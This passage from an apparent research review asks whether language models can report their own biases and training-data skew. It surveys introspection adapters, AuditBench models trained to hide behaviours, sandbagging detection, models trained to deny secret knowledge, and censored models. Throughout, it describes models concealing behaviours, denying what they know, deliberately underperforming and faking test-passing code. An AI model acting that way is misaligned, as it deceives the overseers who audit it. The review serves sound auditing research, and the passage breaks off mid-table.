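### The fixed-point problem

A developer could try to fix poor self-reports by measuring the model's behaviour and training it to report the results. The difficulty is that training changes the model. Let b(M) be the behaviour of model M, and let T(M, b) be the model that results from training M to report behaviour b. After one round, the developer has

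$$M_1 = T(M_0, b(M_0)).$$

This model has learned to report b(M₀), but its behaviour is now b(M₁), so its report is accurate only if training did not change its behaviour. The developer needs a fixed point, a model M* for which M* = T(M₀, b(M*)), so that the model reports the behaviour it has after training.

Blandfort and Pawar tested the problem on models' tendency to say yes, measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". Training made all four models better at predicting this tendency in themselves, including on topics they hadn't trained on. Gemma 4 31B hardly changed its behaviour, and its predictions matched its behaviour before and after training about equally well. Qwen 2.5 72B changed more, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training but at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards,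 so the self-description it had learned was already partly out of date.

Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar use it as their example of a model that describes its old behaviour. But in their published figures, its self-description correlates more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). Either the two figures are labelled the wrong way round or Llama is a counterexample. The existence of the problem doesn't depend on Llama, but the evidence for how large the problem is in practice comes from very few models.

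Training on the yes-saying record improved some reports about demographic bias, although the record never mentioned it. The correlation between Gemma's reports and its behaviour rose from 0.00 to +0.41. Part of that gain came from a change in Gemma's behaviour, since other models' behaviour also predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves 0.29, which may reflect self-knowledge. The corresponding figures for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14, and for two of them the measurements were too noisy to meet the standard the study applied elsewhere. The training produced no general improvement across the other evaluations.

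The fixed-point problem mostly doesn't affect reports about pretraining text. If a developer trains a model to state that 70% of its pretraining documents on some question took one side, the training doesn't change those documents, so the statement stays true. The model might have merely memorised the figure, but the figure wouldn't be out of date. For reports about behaviour, a developer could keep the reporting skill in removable weights, as some researchers have done with introspection adapters, and measure the behaviour with those weights removed.

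### Stated bias and measured bias

Blandfort and Pawar cite *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) among several studies that document lasting gaps between what models state and what they do. People, too, can reject a stereotype and still make the association. A model that associates the words may still be telling the truth when it says "I don't endorse this stereotype", but it would be wrong to say "I make no such association".

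*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) had models judge their own political writing. Seven small open models each wrote articles on 1,000 political topics from Democratic, Republican and neutral points of view. Each model then chose the article it preferred from its own articles on a topic, which were unlabelled and in random order. All seven favoured the Democratic articles. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked them in 76% of two-way choices, and Cohere's model in 52%.

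Kennedy and colleagues present this as a way for models to assess themselves without outside judges. But choosing an article is behaviour, and the models never stated whether they were biased, so the experiment measures D rather than self-report. The models may also have chosen on quality, for example if they wrote better Democratic articles. Human readers identified the intended side only 75% of the time, so the articles didn't always carry the slant that the prompt asked for.

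This experiment could also test self-reports if each model first predicted how often it would pick the Democratic article. Researchers could then compare that prediction with the model's actual choices and with other models' predictions. The seven models would suit this test because they range from near balance to a strong preference, so a generic answer about AI systems would be badly wrong for some of them.

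### Ignorance or concealment

Most of these experiments don't measure what the model itself represents (B), so they provide only indirect clues about whether it is ignorant or concealing what it knows.

The best evidence that models misdescribe themselves out of ignorance, rather than to conceal something, comes from their accuracy by subject. A model has little reason to hide that it is weaker at law than at biology. Other models' results predict which subjects a model will find hard, with a correlation of +0.83, but the models' descriptions of their own accuracy reached only +0.06. The correlation rose to +0.43 when they saw the actual questions, so they could judge difficulty but hadn't applied that knowledge when given only a subject's name.

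The results on forbidden tools look more like concealment. Every model predicted that it would never use one in any situation, which counts as a correlation of zero. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked in which of two situations the model was more likely to use the tool, the answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.21. Answers to questions about AI agents in general correlated at +0.26. The models therefore had some usable information that the direct question didn't bring out, though it seems to have been about AI systems in general. A model that answers "never" about itself might be concealing what it would do, or it might be treating itself as an exception.

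If models were hiding what they know about themselves, they might reveal more when given a safer way to admit it. Survey researchers use list experiments for this purpose. One group of respondents gets a list of harmless behaviours, another gets the same list plus a sensitive one, and everybody says only how many apply. The difference between the groups' averages gives the rate of the sensitive behaviour without anyone admitting to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the six smaller models and found no signal. They also tried asking in slang and remarking that models do this all the time, which produced informative answers about forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick but not from the other models they tried.

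Some models consistently rated themselves most resistant to users' objections in the subjects where they gave way most. Anyone who knew this could reverse the ratings to make useful predictions of the models' behaviour. A model trained to state the opposite of what it represents would produce this pattern, but so would a model that is sincerely overconfident where it is weak.

Blandfort and Pawar accept that their methods can't settle the matter, because an invented answer, a sincere answer borrowed from text about other AI systems, and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript. They propose looking inside an open model while it answers, to see whether its activations contain its own rates. If they did and the model reported something else, the error would be in the report. They left that experiment for later.

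## Training a model to report what training taught it

Models describe their long-standing habits badly, but they can sometimes describe a habit that a researcher has just trained into them. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of choosing the riskier of two lotteries, with no description of what the examples had in common. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. A fine-tuned model's ability to describe a tendency it learned only from examples is called behavioural self-awareness.

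A slanted corpus also teaches mostly by example, so the finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes a model could report the slant. But researchers disagree about where the description comes from. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the models must be using privileged access to their own internals. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) allows for a simpler explanation, that the same training made the models both take risks and call themselves risk-seeking. In that case, the models wouldn't have observed anything about themselves. The two explanations predict the same description as long as nothing disturbs it. Their predictions differ if later training changes the description but not the behaviour, because on the simpler explanation nothing would make the description match the behaviour again.

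### How little it takes

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. They used three tasks from Betley and others: risky choices, writing insecure code, and a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. For each task they compared a large LoRA adapter covering every layer with a rank-one adapter on a single layer. They also tried a steering vector, which adds the same list of numbers to the model's activations for every input. The table gives the share of answers that showed self-awareness.

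| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one adapter, best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One optimised steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Lindsey cites an earlier version of the steering result as a sign of an introspective mechanism, but the result fits the simpler explanation at least as well. A steering vector is the same for every prompt and contains no record of what the model chose. If it pushes the model towards risk in general, it will affect both the choice of lottery and the answer to one of the test questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

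The effect was also specific to each task. In a single Qwen model, the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Using the vector from one task on the other produced self-aware answers only 10 to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that each vector still worked after they removed the part it shared with the other. This adds little, because even a vector with a similarity of −0.27 keeps 96% of its length. The failure to transfer is better evidence, and it suggests that fine-tuning doesn't switch on a general capacity for self-description, so a model that has learned to say it writes insecure code is no closer to saying which political party it favours.

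### Self-ratings before and after repair

If a self-report tracks behaviour, it should change back when the behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned the models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, or on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such training can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code. They then repaired the models by training them on the same questions with correct answers or secure code.

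At each stage the researchers scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful". Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models were close to 0. These are averages over the three sizes:

| Training data | Harm after harmful training | Self-rating | Harm after repair | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
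| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, measured harm and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the versions fall into three stages, and any measure that rose with the harmful training and fell with the repair would correlate strongly with measured harm.

The trivia result may not involve self-awareness. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might also answer "Are you harmless or harmful?" wrongly, and if it used to call itself harmless, the wrong answer is "harmful". Training it on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating. This explanation can't easily account for the models trained on insecure code, which had not been trained to give false answers to questions but still rated themselves as more harmful. Their result is therefore more convincing,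 although the effect is smaller.

Ordinary corrective training seems to have improved the repaired trivia models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything. Their self-ratings fell almost to normal, while much of the harmful behaviour remained, mainly in the two smaller sizes. The levels aren't strictly comparable, because the harm score counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, but Vaugrante and colleagues also note the gap in the smaller models.

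### Stating the weights behind a decision

"Risk-seeking" and "harmful" are broad labels with only one alternative, so a model has a fair chance of choosing the right one. Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who buys condos, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height or natural light. If ω_i is the weight on attribute i, and a_i and b_i are the values of that attribute for two options, the decision-maker picks a over b when

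$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i a_i > \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i b_i.$$

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want from a condo can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

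The researchers then trained the models to state the weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the figure of about 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite as the best result for people reporting their own weights.

In their last experiment, the researchers tested preferences they had not trained into the models. They asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, so the choices reflected what the models already assumed about, for example, Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. Training on the invented weights also improved the models' reports about these native preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is some of the best evidence that training can help a model report a tendency it already had. However, common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because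 the native preferences presumably resemble ordinary human ones and another model might have guessed them as well. The training may also have partly taught the models how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect.

### One adapter for many models

Training a model to describe one tendency at a time is of little use to an auditor, who doesn't know what the tendency is. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that could be attached to many fine-tuned versions of a model to make each one describe its own training. They made 4,760 versions, each trained to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these versions, then asked the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?" On a scale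 from 1 to 5, the answers scored 4.76 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

In another test, each version of the model learned from 100 invented news stories about a single event, and the adapter did well at producing the headline the stories were based on, which appeared in none of them. This is closer to the question about corpus skew than a report on the model's behaviour would be, because the model is reporting on its training text. But skew is a matter of proportion, and every story here was about the same event. Goel and colleagues also found that an adapter trained to name topics was essentially useless for producing headlines, and vice versa.

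Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. It has five steps.

1. Start with a model M, in most experiments Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune many copies of it. Each copy gets a small adapter Δ_i that teaches it a known behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues made 682 copies in eight categories. One copy introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always recommended the cheapest home.
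2. Write a description of each behaviour in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Train a single introspection adapter A, shared by all the copies, to make each copy give its own description in reply to general questions about unusual behaviour.
4. Refine A so that it prefers accurate descriptions to invented ones.
5. Attach A to a model whose behaviour it has never seen, and ask.

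The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,\,x,\,y)}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where x is a question, y is the correct description for copy M_i, and ⊕ means that an adapter is attached. In words, the loss is high when a copy with both adapters attached finds its own correct description improbable, averaged over copies and questions. Training changes only A. The questions don't name the behaviour and the copies all share A, so the loss can become low only if A makes each answer depend on Δ_i, which is where the copies differ.

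For the refinement step, Shenoy and colleagues set aside a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe each one several times, and used another model to score the descriptions from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

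Because the adapter is removable, it also avoids the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

### What the adapters find

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. Their makers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent questions a model, using one auditing tool, and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that examines a model's internals reached 44%. The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses, and the six-point lead is modest.

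The adapter described 50 of the 56 models correctly at least once, so it covers many kinds of behaviour. But an auditor wouldn't know which of its many answers was correct.

Another test used a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide that it was doing so. It had 52 separate habits that all served this purpose. In answers to 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the overall aim. Shenoy and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that the adapter had learned to report a single behaviour per model. A model trained on a biased corpus might similarly list several slanted habits without connecting them to a slant in its training text.

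With the adapter, larger models gave more accurate reports. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Unfamiliar behaviours were much harder to describe. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion model were correct only 1.9% of the time after training on one category and 10.0% after training on five, and adding more categories didn't help.

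Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out information the model already has. A rank-one adapter on a single layer seems too small a change to teach a model to analyse its own weights, yet it achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also found that, in a model that had learned to add safety warnings to everything, words about hazards and protective gear were prominent in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before they could affect the answer.

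If this is right, the model had a representation (B) that never reached its report (R), without being trained to lie. But the words about hazards could reflect the model preparing to add a warning, which is the habit itself rather than a representation of having the habit. Shenoy and colleagues say their results don't establish introspection in the strict sense.

### What the adapters invent

The adapters also report behaviours that aren't there. Two models from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute had learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. If an auditor thought beforehand that a model had a 10% chance of being a sandbagger, one such answer would raise that to only

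$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.330}{0.10 \times 0.330 + 0.90 \times 0.158} \approx 19\%.$$

More answers would help less than one might expect, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The details were also unreliable. The adapter's typical output was that the model needed a password to answer certain questions correctly. This was true of the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set but not of these two models.

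The problem was especially bad when Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, which had no implanted behaviour. Many of the reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it, and then guess, with one model most often guessing "apple".

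An adapter trained on politically slanted models might likewise report a political slant in a model without one. The refinement step helps, and Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, which was more than 90% accurate at identifying whether a model had a given behaviour. Using adapters to detect bias would still require a control group of models known to be unbiased by the chosen standard. Shenoy and colleagues had no suitable harmless models as controls for their sandbagging test.

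### Tendencies that were already there

In all of these tests, the behaviour was added to the model that the adapter had trained on. A skew from pretraining would already be in that model and in every copy of it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this situation in one small experiment. They started with a model that had an AuditBench behaviour, gave copies of it other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only those. They then attached the adapter to the starting model and asked about its behaviour.

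They did this for two behaviours, giving unfailingly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. When the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, models with the adapter reported it in 22% and 26% of answers, respectively. When the behaviour was there from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour.

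Shenoy and colleagues emphasise that the rates stayed above zero, since the adapter could have treated the behaviour as normal for the model. The fall of more than half is at least as important for the question of corpus skew. The adapter may work by detecting changes in the model, which would make it less likely to report a behaviour that was always there. Or it may have learned to omit the behaviour, because every copy had it and none of the correct descriptions mentioned it, so the loss penalised any answer that did. In that case, the training would have unintentionally taught the model to omit something it could have reported.

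Including some copies whose correct description does mention the original behaviour could help tell these explanations apart. If reporting recovered for other original behaviours too, learned omission would be the more likely cause. The results for native preferences in GPT-4o fit learned omission, since training improved those reports and never rewarded the model for leaving the preferences out. But the questions also differed, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about named attributes, while the introspection adapter had to identify what was unusual about the model without being told what to look for. A tendency the model has always had may be easier to report when the question names it.

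The experiment covered only two behaviours and omitted the refinement step. The "original" behaviours also came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, so they were recent, narrow and probably much stronger than a bias spread across millions of documents. The rates of 8% and 10% may therefore be optimistic for biases learned in pretraining.

### Changes that nobody intended

A skew in a corpus is usually an accident, whereas the behaviours in these experiments were deliberate. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied accidental changes. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, for all sorts of purposes, and tested whether each one had made the model more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. If e_c(M) is a model's average compliance score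 in category c, such as fraud or cyberattacks, the shift is

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0),$$

where M_0 is the model before fine-tuning. These measured shifts served as the correct answers, so nobody had to decide in advance what the models should report.

Yoshida and colleagues trained an ordinary introspection adapter and a new design, the delta-aware adapter, on these answers. The delta-aware adapter receives the original model's activations and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the models' activations. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether an unseen model had become safer, riskier or neither. The adapters had not trained on the new categories, such as copyright and political persuasion.

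| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

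Asking the models directly was less accurate than guessing at random (33.3%). The delta-aware adapter did best throughout, but in new categories it was barely more accurate for Gemma than always giving the most common answer. That comparison is a little harsh, since an auditor learns nothing from a method that always gives the same answer. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the adapter got 43.5 for Qwen in new categories, compared with 21.7 for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma the gap was much smaller, 26.3 compared with 22.5.

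The probe did better than the adapters in some other comparisons, so Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classifications don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection. Unlike a probe, adapters can also produce written descriptions of a change, and these were consistently better than those from the models without an adapter.

### Why a pretraining skew is harder

Even the accidental shifts are changes from an earlier model, and the delta-aware adapter needs that model for comparison. When Yoshida and colleagues added the adapter's two inputs together instead of feeding them in separately, its score for judging the direction and size of shifts in new categories fell from 32.5 to 17.5, close to the 16.9 for random guessing.

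Pretraining has no useful earlier model to compare with the finished one. The weights start as random numbers, so the model has no opinions, habits or language. The difference between the two models is everything the finished model has learned, and a skew on nuclear power is a tiny part of that.

The training set is a further obstacle. An introspection adapter learns from copies of a model that differ in a known way. If every copy comes from the same pretrained model, they all have the same pretraining skew, so the adapter can't learn how reports should vary with that skew. It would need many models pretrained on corpora with different known skews. Fine-tuning 682 copies with small adapters is affordable, but pretraining 682 large models is not. Small models would be cheaper, but introspection adapters work worst on them. Continuing the pretraining of an existing model on slanted text, as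 Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2, would produce the variety at a reasonable cost. But the adapter would then learn to report a recent change from an earlier model, which is easier than reporting the skew from the original pretraining.

A single model with a fully public training history, such as OLMo 3, may be a more practical source of labels. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) derives 4,442 groups of prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples and checks whether each bias in the fine-tuned model's answers was already present after pretraining. Researchers could train an adapter to report some of the biases that predate fine-tuning and test it on the rest.

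This would still involve only one model, so the adapter might learn which biases language models generally have. Researchers would need another model's predictions as a control. The labels would also describe the model's answers, not its corpus. For reports on the corpus, researchers would have to count the documents on each side of many separate issues and ask the model for each side's share.

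## Training a model to give a false account

The case for thinking that training could make a model misreport its own bias has three premises.

1. The model has usable information about how its training corpus is skewed.
2. Training can make a model's statements depart from its information while leaving the information in place.
3. Training can do this to statements about training data, as well as to statements about other things.

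A developer can train a model to misreport its training data even if the model can't detect the data's biases. For example, the developer could train it to answer "balanced" to every question about its corpus, even if nobody has counted the documents. But if the model has no information to the contrary, a false answer is just an error it has learned to repeat, and questioning it can't reveal the truth.

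### Whether the model has anything to hide

A model's weights contain information about its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that models' stances closely follow those of their training text, and Mansour and Heckel could estimate the proportions of a known data mixture from models' random output. But in both cases outsiders did the measuring, and a model may not be able to report what its weights contain, just as a person can't report their cholesterol level without a blood test. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their demographic bias, which is easier to observe than a corpus, the answers contained almost nothing specific to the model.

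A developer could avoid this problem by telling the model what it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pretraining, indicates what the developer could include. It gives developers a point for languages only if they list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, with its share, and a point for domains only if they are more specific than "internet data". A model that had learned these figures could use them in an answer.

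Probably few models have been given detailed information about their training data. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), developers usually don't publish the composition of a corpus in detail, although the EU's AI Act now requires summaries of the training data for general-purpose models. The shares of languages and domains in a corpus also don't show which viewpoints it favors. For example, the fact that 12% of a corpus is news doesn't show whether that news supports or opposes nuclear power.

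The first premise is plausible for broad properties such as language, and it is easy to make true by telling the model about them. It remains unproven for a political skew that nobody has described to the model.

### Models that deny what they know

The evidence that training can separate a model's statements from its knowledge is much better. Some of it comes from test models, to which researchers deliberately give a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information and deny having it:

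- One plays a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" without ever saying it.
- One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction was.
- One answers personal questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but claims not to know the user's gender.

To check that the models held these secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the secret information. They asked the word model for hints about a word of its choice, and gave the gender model two-option questions where the right answer depended on a gender the question didn't mention. The models did about as well as the original models when the prompt told them the secret. In one example, which Cywiński and colleagues picked for its clarity, words connected with women were prominent in the gender model's internal activity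 while it was denying knowledge of the user's gender.

The gender model comes closest to misreporting a skew in its training data. It learned that its user was a woman from a few hundred examples that all implied this without stating it, a skew of 50 percentage points if measured against an even split. It then acted on this information and denied having it. But the denial was about the user, and the published tests don't ask the model whether the people in its training examples were mostly men or mostly women. The skew was also total, which may be much easier for a model to learn than a pattern that holds in four out of five examples.

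The model's denial also sounds reasonable. In the published example, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender and couldn't determine it from the conversation. The second claim is true, and the original model could have made both honestly. Fine-tuning gave the model new information but trained it to keep giving the old answer, which was now a misreport.

### Confessing until further training

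*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject because its models are trained to conceal their own tendencies. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapters on this collection, which combines 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting each and two kinds of concealment training, for a total of 56 models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Two of the behaviours are political: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

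Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that displayed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model trained on many statements that PRISM-4 favours Russia can simply repeat that description, whereas a model trained only on examples must infer it, as a model with a skewed corpus would have to.

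Before any concealment training, all the models trained on documents often confessed when asked about themselves, but most of those trained on examples didn't confess reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models to resist admitting their behaviour. Confessions became much rarer, especially with the stronger of the two kinds of concealment training, but the models went on behaving as before.

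Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their hidden behaviours. That is fair for the document group. Those models could describe what they did, and after more training they mostly stopped describing it but kept doing it, which demonstrates the second premise well. Most models in the example group did not reliably confess even before that training, so their later silence may only mean that they were unaware of the behaviour. Unfortunately, this is the group that resembles a model with a corpus skew.

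Concealment training may also remove a model's description of a habit but leave the habit. Introspection adapters could later draw a correct description from most of the 56 models, which is evidence against this, although an adapter may construct part of the description.

These models are artificial in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make behaviours easier to find than ones that arise diffusely, and Cywiński and colleagues give a similar warning about the secrets they trained their models to keep. Llama was also trained to play the part of PRISM-4, so Smith and colleagues' objection about role-playing applies here too.

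### When training changes the belief instead

Training on a false account could also make the model believe it, which is the most serious difficulty for the second premise. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied when this happens. They first fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness from slightly off to absurd. Afterwards, they measured what the model believed in three ways, and the results disagreed:

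- When it wrote its own answer, the model was about as wrong as its training data.
- When it had to choose between given answers, its probabilities still favoured the true one.
- A probe trained to detect truthfulness from the model's activations had more trouble telling the trained falsehoods from the truth, and the difficulty grew with the wrongness of the data.

It is hard to say what this model believes, because its answers depend on the form of the question. Its written answers are misreports if we judge its beliefs by the multiple-choice test, but closer to sincere mistakes if we judge them by the probe.

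A second experiment changed one fact at a time. From 20 recent events on Wikipedia, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept the 12 where the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained copies of it on a false outcome. One version of the training data framed the falsehood as something to assert. The other version made it part of a coherent story in which it was true. The measure of how much of the original belief survived was

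$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where the first two terms are the probe's average scores for true and false statements about the event, and σ is the spread of its scores on unrelated text. A value well above zero means that the model still represents the truth, and a value below zero means that the falsehood has replaced it.

All the copies trained to assert the falsehood did so, but they varied in how much they still believed the truth. With the coherent story, most copies ended up below zero on this measure of belief. Two developers could therefore train the same model to assert the same falsehood, and one would get a model that misreports what it believes while the other got a model that is wrong. A user couldn't tell them apart by asking about the event.

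The copies that still represented the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions that test for harmful attitudes. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of questions, apparently leaving out a fact about Pluto that didn't fit, and 0.77 on another. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In the mathematics experiment, misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. If this holds generally, a developer who trained a model to contradict what it knew about its corpus might also make it misbehave elsewhere, which could reveal the deception. But the two versions of the data also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't prove that the surviving belief in the truth caused the misalignment.

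Someone reading the training data would have seen little sign of a problem. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, scoring for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The same two screens flagged 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A few hundred answers stating that a corpus was balanced would look even more harmless.

The choice of facts in this study matters a great deal for corpus skew, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dropped the eight events on which the model had no strong view. Any representation a model has of the balance of its training articles on nuclear power is probably weaker than its view of a well-reported event, and may be easier to overwrite. If so, training the model to say "balanced" would be more likely to produce a sincere mistake than a misreport. No one has tested this directly.

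### Censorship in released models

Outside of models built for research, the best evidence comes from Casademunt and colleagues' study of censored Chinese models. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions about 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. They asked Qwen3-32B each question five times, kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, and used 10 of those to tune the methods and 90 to test them.

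To establish the correct facts, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that doesn't censor these topics. They counted a fact only if it came up at least three times and another model confirmed it. The standard is therefore what two American models agree on, which seems good enough for establishing whether soldiers shot protesters but less good for contested matters.

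The 90 selected questions tend to produce falsehoods rather than refusals, because falsehoods received a low accuracy score and refusals a middling one. Both models still told the truth some of the time. In a single ordinary answer, Qwen3-32B mentioned 44.9% of the facts, and 36.6% of its answers contained at least one falsehood. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, mentioned 14.1% of the facts and included a falsehood in 45.4% of its answers.

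After the researchers fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which touched on the censored topics, the models stated the facts they had suppressed. This is stronger evidence that they held those facts. The researchers pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as mentioned if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ten answers pooled | Facts mentioned | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
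|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| After general honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Longer answers could explain some of the rise in facts mentioned, but they wouldn't halve the share of facts contradicted. The extra facts can't have come from the training examples, so they must already have been in the model. The gain was smaller in the larger model, from 68.8% to 77.3%, because ten ordinary answers already revealed most of the facts.

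It's less clear that honesty itself made the difference. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, as did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by weakening the model's ability to hide information. If so, the model's knowledge is intact and the censorship hiding it is fairly superficial, as the second premise describes.

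No method removed all the falsehoods. The best result came from a technique that cut the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%. The comparison model made errors in 3.9% of its answers, so DeepSeek's remaining rate was close to normal. The much smaller Qwen model still contradicted a fifth of the facts after its honesty training.

### Judging its own answers

The researchers also had the censored models judge the accuracy of their own answers. In one version, the prompt presented the answer as another model's work. In the other, the researchers followed up by asking the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, averages the share of false answers that the model flags and the share of true answers that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

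| Answers by | Judge and question | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
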